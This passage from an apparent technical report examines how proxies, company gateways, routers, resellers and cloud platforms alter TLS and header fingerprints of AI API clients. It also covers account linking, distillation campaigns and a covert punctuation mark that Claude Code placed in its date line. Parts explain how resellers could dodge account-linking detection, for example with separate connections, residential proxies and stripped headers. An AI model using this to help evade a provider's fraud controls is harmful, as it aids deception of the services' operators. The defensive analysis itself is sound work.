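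Part of the client's fingerprint can survive inspection. The Blue Coat proxy copied the client's ciphers into its own ClientHello, so the JA4_b value may still be the client's even if the rest of the fingerprint is not. *Monsters in the Middleboxes*, by Fisher and Valenta, describes an intermediate case, in which a connection presented as Chrome 47 offered 13 ciphers instead of 15. The 13 were in Chrome's order, and the two missing ones used ChaCha20. The handshake matched one that Cloudflare had on file for Sophos antivirus. A server can detect the similarity to Chrome's cipher list only if it keeps the raw list.

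An inspecting proxy doesn't need to change the headers, so most SDK labels should survive, but some proxies do change them. Durumeric and colleagues found nearly 3 million connections with the User-Agent `Mozilla/4.0 (compatible;)`, a generic value that Blue Coat devices often substitute for the browser's own. About 75% of these connections also had a header that Blue Coat adds. Across the shopping sites, 14% of the impossible handshakes came with a header such as Via or X-Forwarded-For, which proxies add to identify the proxy or pass on the client's address.

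The newest measurements are from 2019. Fisher and Valenta of Cloudflare estimated that 11.3% of requests to Cloudflare were intercepted in March, or 18.6% of those with a recognisable User-Agent. Later that year, PortSwigger's *Researchers aiming to make MITMEngine more accurate and flexible* quoted about 16% from Cloudflare's public dashboard. The dashboard counted only requests with recognisable User-Agents, so the 16% should be compared with the 18.6% and does not indicate growth.

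None of these percentages applies to API traffic. Durumeric and colleagues' first estimate for Cloudflare was 31%, inflated by scripts with false browser names. They got 10.9% after removing those scripts, partly by leaving out cloud and hosting companies, where many API programs run. Traffic from a program on a rented server is unlikely to pass through an office proxy or antivirus software, but traffic from a developer's coding agent on an office laptop may well do so.

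Inspection also makes some legitimate requests look contradictory. A request with a Python SDK's labels and a handshake that Python can't make may come from an imitator, or from an ordinary bank employee whose traffic is inspected. Durumeric and colleagues separated the two by counting the User-Agents seen with each fingerprint, since an interception product should have many and a crawler with a false name only a few. They dropped fingerprints with fewer than 50 User-Agents, which lowered the measured interception rate at the shopping sites from 6.8% to 6.2%. An API provider could count SDK labels the same way. If one odd handshake arrives with Python, JavaScript, Java and Go labels from hundreds of accounts, an inspection product is the most likely cause.

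### What a company gateway keeps

An inspecting proxy handles whatever passes through the network. A company can instead run a gateway only for AI models and configure its developers' programs to call the gateway's address rather than the provider's. The gateway checks who is calling, records the cost and forwards the request to the provider.

Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide* divides what Claude Code sends into parts that a gateway must forward unchanged and parts that it may read and then drop.

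| Header | Rule for the gateway |
|---|---|
| `anthropic-version` | Forward unchanged |
| `anthropic-beta` | Forward unchanged |
| `anthropic-workspace-id` | Forward if the request goes on to the Claude Platform on AWS |
| `Authorization` | Forward if the developer's own claude.ai login pays for the request; otherwise the gateway may consume it |
| `x-claude-code-session-id` | May consume |
| `x-claude-code-agent-id` and its parent's ID | May consume |
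| Everything else, including User-Agent and the X-Stainless labels | May consume |

The Claude Code request printed by eunomia-dev had sixteen headers. A gateway that did only what these rules require would preserve two of them, or three with a claude.ai login. The operating system, processor type, runtime, timeout and original header order would be lost, and the JA4H fingerprint would describe the gateway rather than the client.

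Anthropic warns gateway operators not to filter the `anthropic-beta` header, because its list of trial features changes from one Claude Code release to the next. The forwarded header therefore roughly indicates the client's release and settings.

The request body can contain more exact information about the client. Claude Code puts a short attribution block at the start of the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with each request. The block contains the client's version and a fingerprint of the conversation, which is unrelated to TLS. Anthropic asks gateways to forward the system prompt unchanged. If a gateway does so, the provider can still read the Claude Code version, even though no trace of the client's TLS library remains. The customer can turn the block off with one setting.

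Since version 2.1.273, Claude Code has by default sent a group of optional routing headers when it calls Anthropic directly, including `x-claude-code-request-class` on every request. It omits them by default when it calls a gateway, because some proxies reject unknown headers. If a request's attribution block shows version 2.1.273 or later but these headers are missing, the request probably came through a gateway, unless the developer turned them off.

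Claude Code also makes a few calls that bypass the gateway. It contacts `api.anthropic.com` directly to check whether fast mode is available before using it, and whether a web domain is safe before fetching a page from it. Unless the network blocks or inspects these calls, Anthropic's servers receive the laptop's own ClientHello. Anthropic would need an identifier that appears in both sets of traffic, or very close timing, to link that ClientHello to requests that come through the gateway.

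### Routers, resellers and cloud platforms

A model router accepts requests in one format and passes each to one of several companies' models. It has to translate many of them, so the body that reaches the provider has the router's layout, and SDK labels from the customer may no longer match it. If the router uses its own API keys, all its customers' requests come from one provider account. If customers supply their own keys, the provider sees many accounts with the same TLS fingerprint.

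A reseller buys access and sells it to others. Technically, it can work like a router, but it has a commercial reason to withhold its customers' identities, and a dishonest reseller can write any headers it likes.

When a cloud company hosts the model, the customer's TLS connection ends on the cloud company's machines. Claude Code adapts its requests to the platform. For Amazon Bedrock, it puts the beta values in the request body and sends only those that the platform accepts. The body also has a version field, which identifies the platform's own variant of the API and has a different value from the `anthropic-version` header. According to Anthropic, the cloud platforms' Claude endpoints also read the attribution block. The data that the model's developer receives depends on its agreement with the cloud company and may not include the customer's handshake. If an actor has one account with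 the developer and another with the cloud company, each company probably holds only part of the evidence.

| Intermediary | Who sees the client's ClientHello | Handshake the provider sees | Client headers that reach the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaying proxy | The proxy and the provider | The client's | All |
| Inspecting proxy | The proxy | The proxy's, sometimes with the client's ciphers | Usually most |
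| Company gateway | The gateway | The gateway's | Those the API needs, and any others the company keeps |
| Model router | The router | The router's | Probably few, especially after translation |
| Reseller | The reseller | The reseller's | Whatever the reseller chooses |
| Cloud platform | The cloud company | The cloud company's, if any | Depends on the agreement |

Traffic can also pass through more than one intermediary. If an office proxy decrypts it before it reaches the company's gateway, only the proxy receives the client's ClientHello, and the gateway receives the proxy's.

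### Many customers, one fingerprint

The honeysite study shows the merging on a tiny scale. In it, cURL and wget shared the Cloudflare fingerprint `t13d1412h2_e33ad33b3d25_6b314db333b6`, with 14 ciphers and HTTP/2, although wget's own ClientHello had 75 ciphers and no ALPN. The network address was also Cloudflare's, so the researchers' server could not have distinguished the two programs from the TLS and IP evidence.

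Two accounts can therefore match even when their clients have nothing in common. Suppose 5,000 of a provider's million accounts connect through the same gateway product, with each account holder's employer running its own instance. With m at 0.9, a match on the product's fingerprint has a weight of 7.5 bits, far below the 13.3 bits needed to make a link as likely as not. Those 7.5 bits reflect only the choice of gateway and contain no information about the program behind it.

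A mismatch between fingerprints can be just as misleading. If a developer uses one account in the office and another at home, the provider may see the company proxy's handshake for the first and the laptop's own handshake for the second, even though the program is the same.

### One operator, many accounts

Re-origination can also link accounts that their fingerprints would not otherwise connect. Suppose an operator holds 300 accounts and resells access through a single relay, a setup that Anthropic has reported in practice. The buyers use Python, Node and Go, but all 300 accounts show the relay's fingerprint instead of the mixture they would show without it.

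If the relay uses Go's default settings, the shared handshake is weak evidence, since 5% of all accounts in the earlier example had it. The operator can also route the relay's traffic through residential proxies to give the accounts different addresses. Three other traces are harder to avoid.

A relay that keeps connections open may send requests with several API keys over the same connection. A provider that logs connections would then know that those keys passed through one machine. Preventing this requires opening separate connections for each account and not reusing saved TLS sessions across accounts.

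Upgrade timing can also distinguish one shared relay from many copies of the same software. When an operator updates a relay shared by 300 accounts, all of them change fingerprint in the same minute. Accounts behind 50 separate installations of a gateway product would change on 50 different schedules.

The HTTP headers may also contradict the TLS handshake. If the relay forwards the buyers' SDK labels, the provider sees Python and JavaScript labels on connections with Go's handshake. If the relay removes the labels or replaces them with a single set, 300 supposedly unrelated customers have identical headers.

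All three traces point to a shared machine, but an honest company's gateway also produces them. Anthropic's rules allow developers to use their own claude.ai logins through a company gateway, so hundreds of real employees may appear as hundreds of accounts with the same handshake, the same upgrade schedule and shared connections. A model router that accepts customers' own keys looks similar, even though its customers are unrelated. To tell these cases apart, the provider has to find out who owns the machine and who pays for the accounts. Working hours may help a little. Interception of connections to the Firefox update servers settled at about 2% on weekends and rose on weekdays, which Durumeric and colleagues attribute to corporate proxies.

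### What the intermediary would have to pass on

The intermediary could restore most of what the provider has lost by adding a few items to each request:

- **A customer identifier.** A random string is enough, as long as each customer keeps the same one. The provider could then act against one customer of a router without cutting off the others.
- **The client's TLS fingerprint.** Apache Traffic Server's plugin already adds a `ja4` header to forwarded requests, and a second header, `x-ja4-via`, with the name of the proxy that computed the value. The raw lists would be better still.
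- **The client's original headers in their original order.** The provider could compare these with the handshake, as it does for direct customers.
- **The client's IP address.** Without it, every customer of a gateway appears to be in the gateway's data centre.

The customer identifier matters most because it immediately separates two router customers who both use the default Python SDK. A forwarded JA4 would not separate them, since it is no more distinctive than one the provider computes itself. One actor can still sign up with the router twice, and the router then has the same account-linking problem as the provider.

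The intermediary writes all of these headers, including the fingerprint, so they are declared signals. The provider should accept them only on connections from intermediaries that it has authenticated, because otherwise any client could send a false `ja4` value with its own request. An authenticated reseller can still lie, for example by reporting 300 invented customers, each with a plausible fingerprint, to hide one large buyer. To test for this, the provider can buy access from the reseller, make calls with an SDK whose handshake it has recorded, and check whether the correct fingerprint arrives with a single, stable identifier. Passing the test shows only that the reseller was honest about that one customer, so the provider would need to repeat it from several accounts that the reseller cannot recognise.

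## What AI providers report and what they add to their clients

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time, compared with 300 for the reseller in the last example. Networks like this resell Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to buyers in China, where Anthropic does not sell it. They spread their traffic over Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that offer Claude, and they replace each account that Anthropic bans.

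Anthropic's main complaint was about distillation, which is training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic mentions |
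|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure indicators, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

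The average across the campaigns is about 700 exchanges per account, but Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so its average must have been more than 3,400. Anthropic says that Moonshot's mixture of account types made the accounts harder to link to each other.

Anthropic does not say whether the proxy network's 20,000 accounts are among the 24,000. If they are, one operator held most of the accounts in the report. But that operator mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated requests from its many customers, so linking the accounts to the network would not have shown which requests came from a laboratory.

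### What "request metadata" might include

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure indicators. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic's post does not define "request metadata" or mention TLS, HTTP or SDK fingerprints. The term could cover a JA4 value, the time of a call or the name of the model.

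Fingerprints cannot explain the most striking results, including the match to a Moonshot manager's public profile, because a TLS fingerprint identifies a library rather than a person. To trace accounts to particular researchers, Anthropic must have had something more personal, such as a name, an email address or a username. One possible source is the optional `metadata` field in Anthropic's API, where a customer can put an identifier for the person using its program. If a laboratory's requests came through a reseller, Anthropic received the reseller's TLS handshake rather than the laboratory's.

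Fingerprints more likely helped group the accounts. A relay with thousands of accounts may produce the same handshake for all of them, and a match is more likely to be correct when the network is large. In a population of a million accounts, one in 50 would belong to a 20,000-account network, compared with one in 10,000 for the 100-account actor in the earlier worked example. An analyst who has found one of the network's accounts therefore needs much less evidence to link the next.

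Anthropic could also group the accounts by their prompts. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. An actor can change its TLS library in an afternoon, but it has to keep sending prompts about a skill to collect training data on it. Anthropic says it has built "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to detect distillation in API traffic. The term probably refers to usage patterns like this one, not to JA3 or JA4.

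When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also try a new model on its first day, so the switch alone would be weak evidence that accounts are linked. The same applies to upgrading an SDK on release day.

Outsiders can't check the attribution, because the post contains no logs, addresses or account records. There is some independent evidence of distillation. Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, cites researchers from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences who found substantial signs of distillation in most of the Chinese models they tested. One of Alibaba's Qwen models repeatedly resembled Claude and sometimes gave its name as Claude. Such tests examine the finished model, so they can't show which accounts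 supplied the training data. Some of the resemblance could also come from Claude answers that other people posted online.

### Alibaba, Google and OpenAI

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to US senators and White House officials. It said that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. Alibaba had no comment. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* dates the campaign from 22 April to 5 June.

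The exchanges average about 26 per account per day over those 45 days. A developer with a coding agent could easily make that many in a morning. If the real traffic was spread roughly evenly, a limit on each account's volume would have missed the campaign, and Anthropic could only have found it by looking at many accounts together.

Google's figures are much smaller. In February, The Hacker News reported that Google's threat intelligence group had disrupted attempts, involving more than 100,000 prompts, to extract the reasoning abilities of its Gemini models. Google added that such attacks mainly threaten companies that build and sell models, not ordinary users. OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission, according to Music Business Worldwide. None of these figures includes the number of accounts the companies linked by their client software.

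The three American companies now exchange information about distillation attempts, according to Eastland. Anthropic says it also gives "technical indicators" to cloud companies and the authorities, but doesn't list the indicators. A JA4 value would be easy to share, because every company can compute it the same way. A relay that resells models from several providers might well show the same value to each provider.

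Sharing fingerprints would also spread mistakes. The public list of malware fingerprints that Anderson and McGrew tested mostly matched harmless software, and a list of "distillation fingerprints" could do the same if it included the fingerprint of a popular Go gateway. Each company would have to count how many of its honest customers share a listed fingerprint before acting on it.

### Marks that survive a relay

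JA4 and the other passive fingerprints use what a client has to send anyway. A provider that publishes its own client can also have it send extra information. The SDK headers are a mild example, but a relay can remove them and the request will still work.

The system prompt is harder for a reseller to discard, because removing its instructions would make the product worse. A mark in the prompt can therefore reach the provider even when the client's ClientHello and most of its headers do not.

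Anthropic documents one mark of this kind, Claude Code's attribution block, which is described in the previous section. Its API removes the block before the model processes the prompt. According to the documentation, the identifiers Claude Code sends for its individual agents also last only as long as the agent does, and do not permanently identify a user or device. None of these marks would show Anthropic that two accounts share an owner.

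In June 2026 developers found another mark, which Anthropic had not documented.

### The altered date line

Claude Code gives the model the date in a sentence such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." On 30 June, Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, showed that under certain conditions the program changed the punctuation of this sentence to carry information. This is a form of steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. A Reddit user, LegitMichel777, published the discovery first, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* describes the two findings as independent.

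The code ran only if the user had set Claude Code to send its requests to an address other than Anthropic's own. People do this to use a company gateway, a model router or a reseller. The program then checked three things:

- **The time zone.** It looked for the two settings that cover mainland China, Shanghai and Urumqi.
- **The address.** It compared the server's name with a list of Chinese companies, resellers and gateways.
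- **Laboratory names.** It searched the server's name for eleven keywords, including "deepseek", "moonshot" and "minimax".

If the time zone was Chinese, slashes replaced the hyphens in the date. The other two results determined which of four nearly identical characters appeared as the apostrophe in "Today's", so there were eight possible marks in total. Malwarebytes, a security company, notes that most developers would have seen nothing odd in their logs.

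In *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, Schmalbach (2026) compared several releases and found that the mark first appeared in version 2.1.91, which The Decoder says was released on 2 April. The code was still present in version 2.1.196 at the end of June.

For a reseller's customer, the mark would have worked like this:

1. The customer enters the reseller's address in Claude Code.
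2. Claude Code finds the address on its list and changes the apostrophe.
3. The reseller forwards the prompt to Anthropic, using an API key from one of its own accounts.
4. Anthropic receives the altered sentence and learns that someone is probably using this account to resell access.

The published evidence covers the first two steps. Schmalbach ran the code locally and did not capture live traffic, and notes that the third step depends on the router. Thereallo assumed that Anthropic's servers read the mark, and Anthropic's later explanation of the mark's purpose supports this. Anthropic has not published how many accounts the mark exposed or what happened to them.

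Some early descriptions of the code were too broad. Schmalbach found that it did not look up the user's public IP address or check for a VPN. A person in Shanghai whose Claude Code called Anthropic's normal address would have sent an unmarked sentence, with or without a VPN. Schmalbach therefore calls the code "covert route fingerprinting" rather than proven spyware.

### What the mark could say about two accounts

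The mark describes a route that many people can use. Any address that matched one of the list's 147 entries and none of the keywords produced the same apostrophe, so two accounts with that apostrophe could belong to one reseller or to two competitors. If 500 accounts in a million showed it, a match would have a weight of at most 11.0 bits, less than the 13.3 bits needed in the worked example to make a link as likely as not.

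The list was also broad. Its first entry, `cn`, covered every server name ending in ".cn", so a reseller with such an address got the same mark as an ordinary company running an internal gateway in China. A reseller with a new ".com" address that was not on the list got the normal apostrophe.

The mark may have been more informative about how many people used one account. An account with a single user in Berlin should always send the date with hyphens. If requests with the same API key contain both hyphens and slashes within a few minutes, they probably come from computers in different time zones. That would be a reason to look for a reseller, although a company with offices in Germany and China would produce the same pattern.

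### Anthropic's reply

Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer who works on Claude Code, replied on X on 30 June that the code was an experiment the company had begun in March to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He wrote that Anthropic had since introduced stronger measures and had been meaning to remove the code for some time. 屠 (2026) reports in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码*, an article from the Chinese developer site CSDN, that Shihipar promised a 1 July release without the code.

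The article also notes that Shihipar did not dispute the developers' technical findings or explain why Anthropic had never told users about the code, which no release notes had mentioned. Anthropic did not immediately answer Belanger's questions. A spokesperson told the Washington Post that distillation by Chinese laboratories is a serious threat to national security. That is a reason to look for resellers, but it does not explain why Anthropic kept the code secret.

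Three days after the discovery, Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code at work. Shen (2026), in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*, reports that the company had put the program on a list of high-risk software. Belanger quotes an internal memo that mentions "back-door risks", but the published analyses had not found a back door. A back door normally lets an outsider into a computer, and the date line only sent information out.

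Alibaba had other reasons to distance itself from Claude Code. Anthropic had accused the company of distillation a few weeks earlier, and Alibaba's name was on the list inside the tool. AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says*, a Reuters report, adds that employees were to use Alibaba's own coding platform, Qoder, instead.

### Should Anthropic have told users?

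The critics accepted Anthropic's aim. Thereallo wrote that detecting resellers makes sense and that the feature was not malicious, and Schmalbach listed fraud, resold subscriptions and distillation as real problems. They objected that Anthropic had hidden the signal. Claude Code can read files and run commands on a developer's computer, and Thereallo argued that hiding one function of such a program makes a company's other privacy promises harder to believe.

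Users also couldn't choose whether to send the signal, because they didn't know about it. @IT's *Claude Codeの"見えないシステムプロンプト改変"が物議* (2026) reports that the security outlet International Cyber Digest considers it normal for software companies to collect usage data. When a company documents what it collects, customers can change a setting or block the traffic.

One defence of keeping the mark secret is that resellers would have removed an announced mark at once, so it would not have caught anyone. This defence has some merit, since the date line stayed secret for three months and any relay could have rewritten it once Thereallo published the details.

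The mark was secret, but two independent developers found it by reading the program, and a reseller with thousands of accounts has far more reason to read it than they had. Thereallo considered the mark trivial to defeat and concluded that it mostly penalised ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate setups. That conclusion may go too far, since some resellers are careless, and only Anthropic knows how many the mark caught.

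As a better compromise, Schmalbach suggested telling customers that prompts may include routing information. This notice would have warned a company that its gateway's address could affect what Claude Code sends, without revealing which characters to look for. The company could then have asked for details or chosen another tool.

### What a privacy policy covers

AI providers' privacy policies generally describe technical data in broad categories, such as IP address, device type, operating system and time zone, and usually list security and fraud prevention among the purposes for collecting it. The category "device and connection information" covers a TLS fingerprint even if the policy doesn't mention TLS, and it could also cover the time zone check in Claude Code.

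That wording describes the kind of data a provider may hold, but not how the provider gets it. Every client has to send a ClientHello, and the provider chooses whether to store it with the account and for how long. For the date line, Anthropic wrote code that read settings on the customer's computer and put the result in the prompt. Most people who read "time zone" in a policy would probably not expect the provider to encode it in the punctuation of a sentence.

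Terms may also differ between a provider's products. *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, compares the privacy terms for Anthropic's web, mobile, desktop and coding clients. API access differs again because a business normally has a contract with the provider, and the people who use the business's product may never see the provider's policy.

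A provider could set out a clear account-linking policy in a short paragraph. It could state that it stores connection fingerprints and client labels, uses them to look for related accounts, and deletes them after a stated period, and explain how customers can appeal a wrong decision based on a shared fingerprint. Publishing this would do little to make the fingerprints less useful, since any actor who has read about JA4 already assumes that large providers compute it.

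### Tokens and signed requests

Cryptography lets a provider check a claim it would otherwise have to trust. Developers have reported that Claude Code sends a token that Anthropic's server can verify. Web Bot Auth, an open method that came out of work at the IETF, has a similar purpose for programs that visit websites. It uses the IETF's standard for signing HTTP messages.

The company that operates an agent creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its website. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign selected parts of the message, such as the server's name and the signature's expiry time. The server fetches the public key and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the sender had the private key.

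Requiring signatures would have stopped the scanners that posed as ClaudeBot and five other crawlers in GreyNoise's study. The scanners could copy a User-Agent exactly, but they could not produce a valid signature without the secret key. A website could therefore have rejected them without examining their handshakes.

When an agent calls a provider through a gateway, it signs the gateway's server name, not the provider's, so the signature no longer matches once the gateway forwards the request. The gateway can sign the new request with its own key, but that proves only that the gateway sent it.

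Even a valid signature is weak evidence of who owns an account. Suppose 10,000 customers use the same hosted agent, each with their own account at an AI provider. If the agent's operator signs every request with one key, that key is linked to all 10,000 accounts. It identifies the agent more reliably than a JA4 value does, but a match between two accounts is no better evidence that they share an owner.

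Giving each customer a separate key does not solve the problem either. Someone with ten accounts can create ten keys in a few seconds, and nothing in the keys shows that they have the same owner. A careless actor might use one private key for all ten accounts. That would be very strong evidence of a common owner, because unrelated people would practically never generate the same key by chance, unless the key came with a container image that anyone can download.
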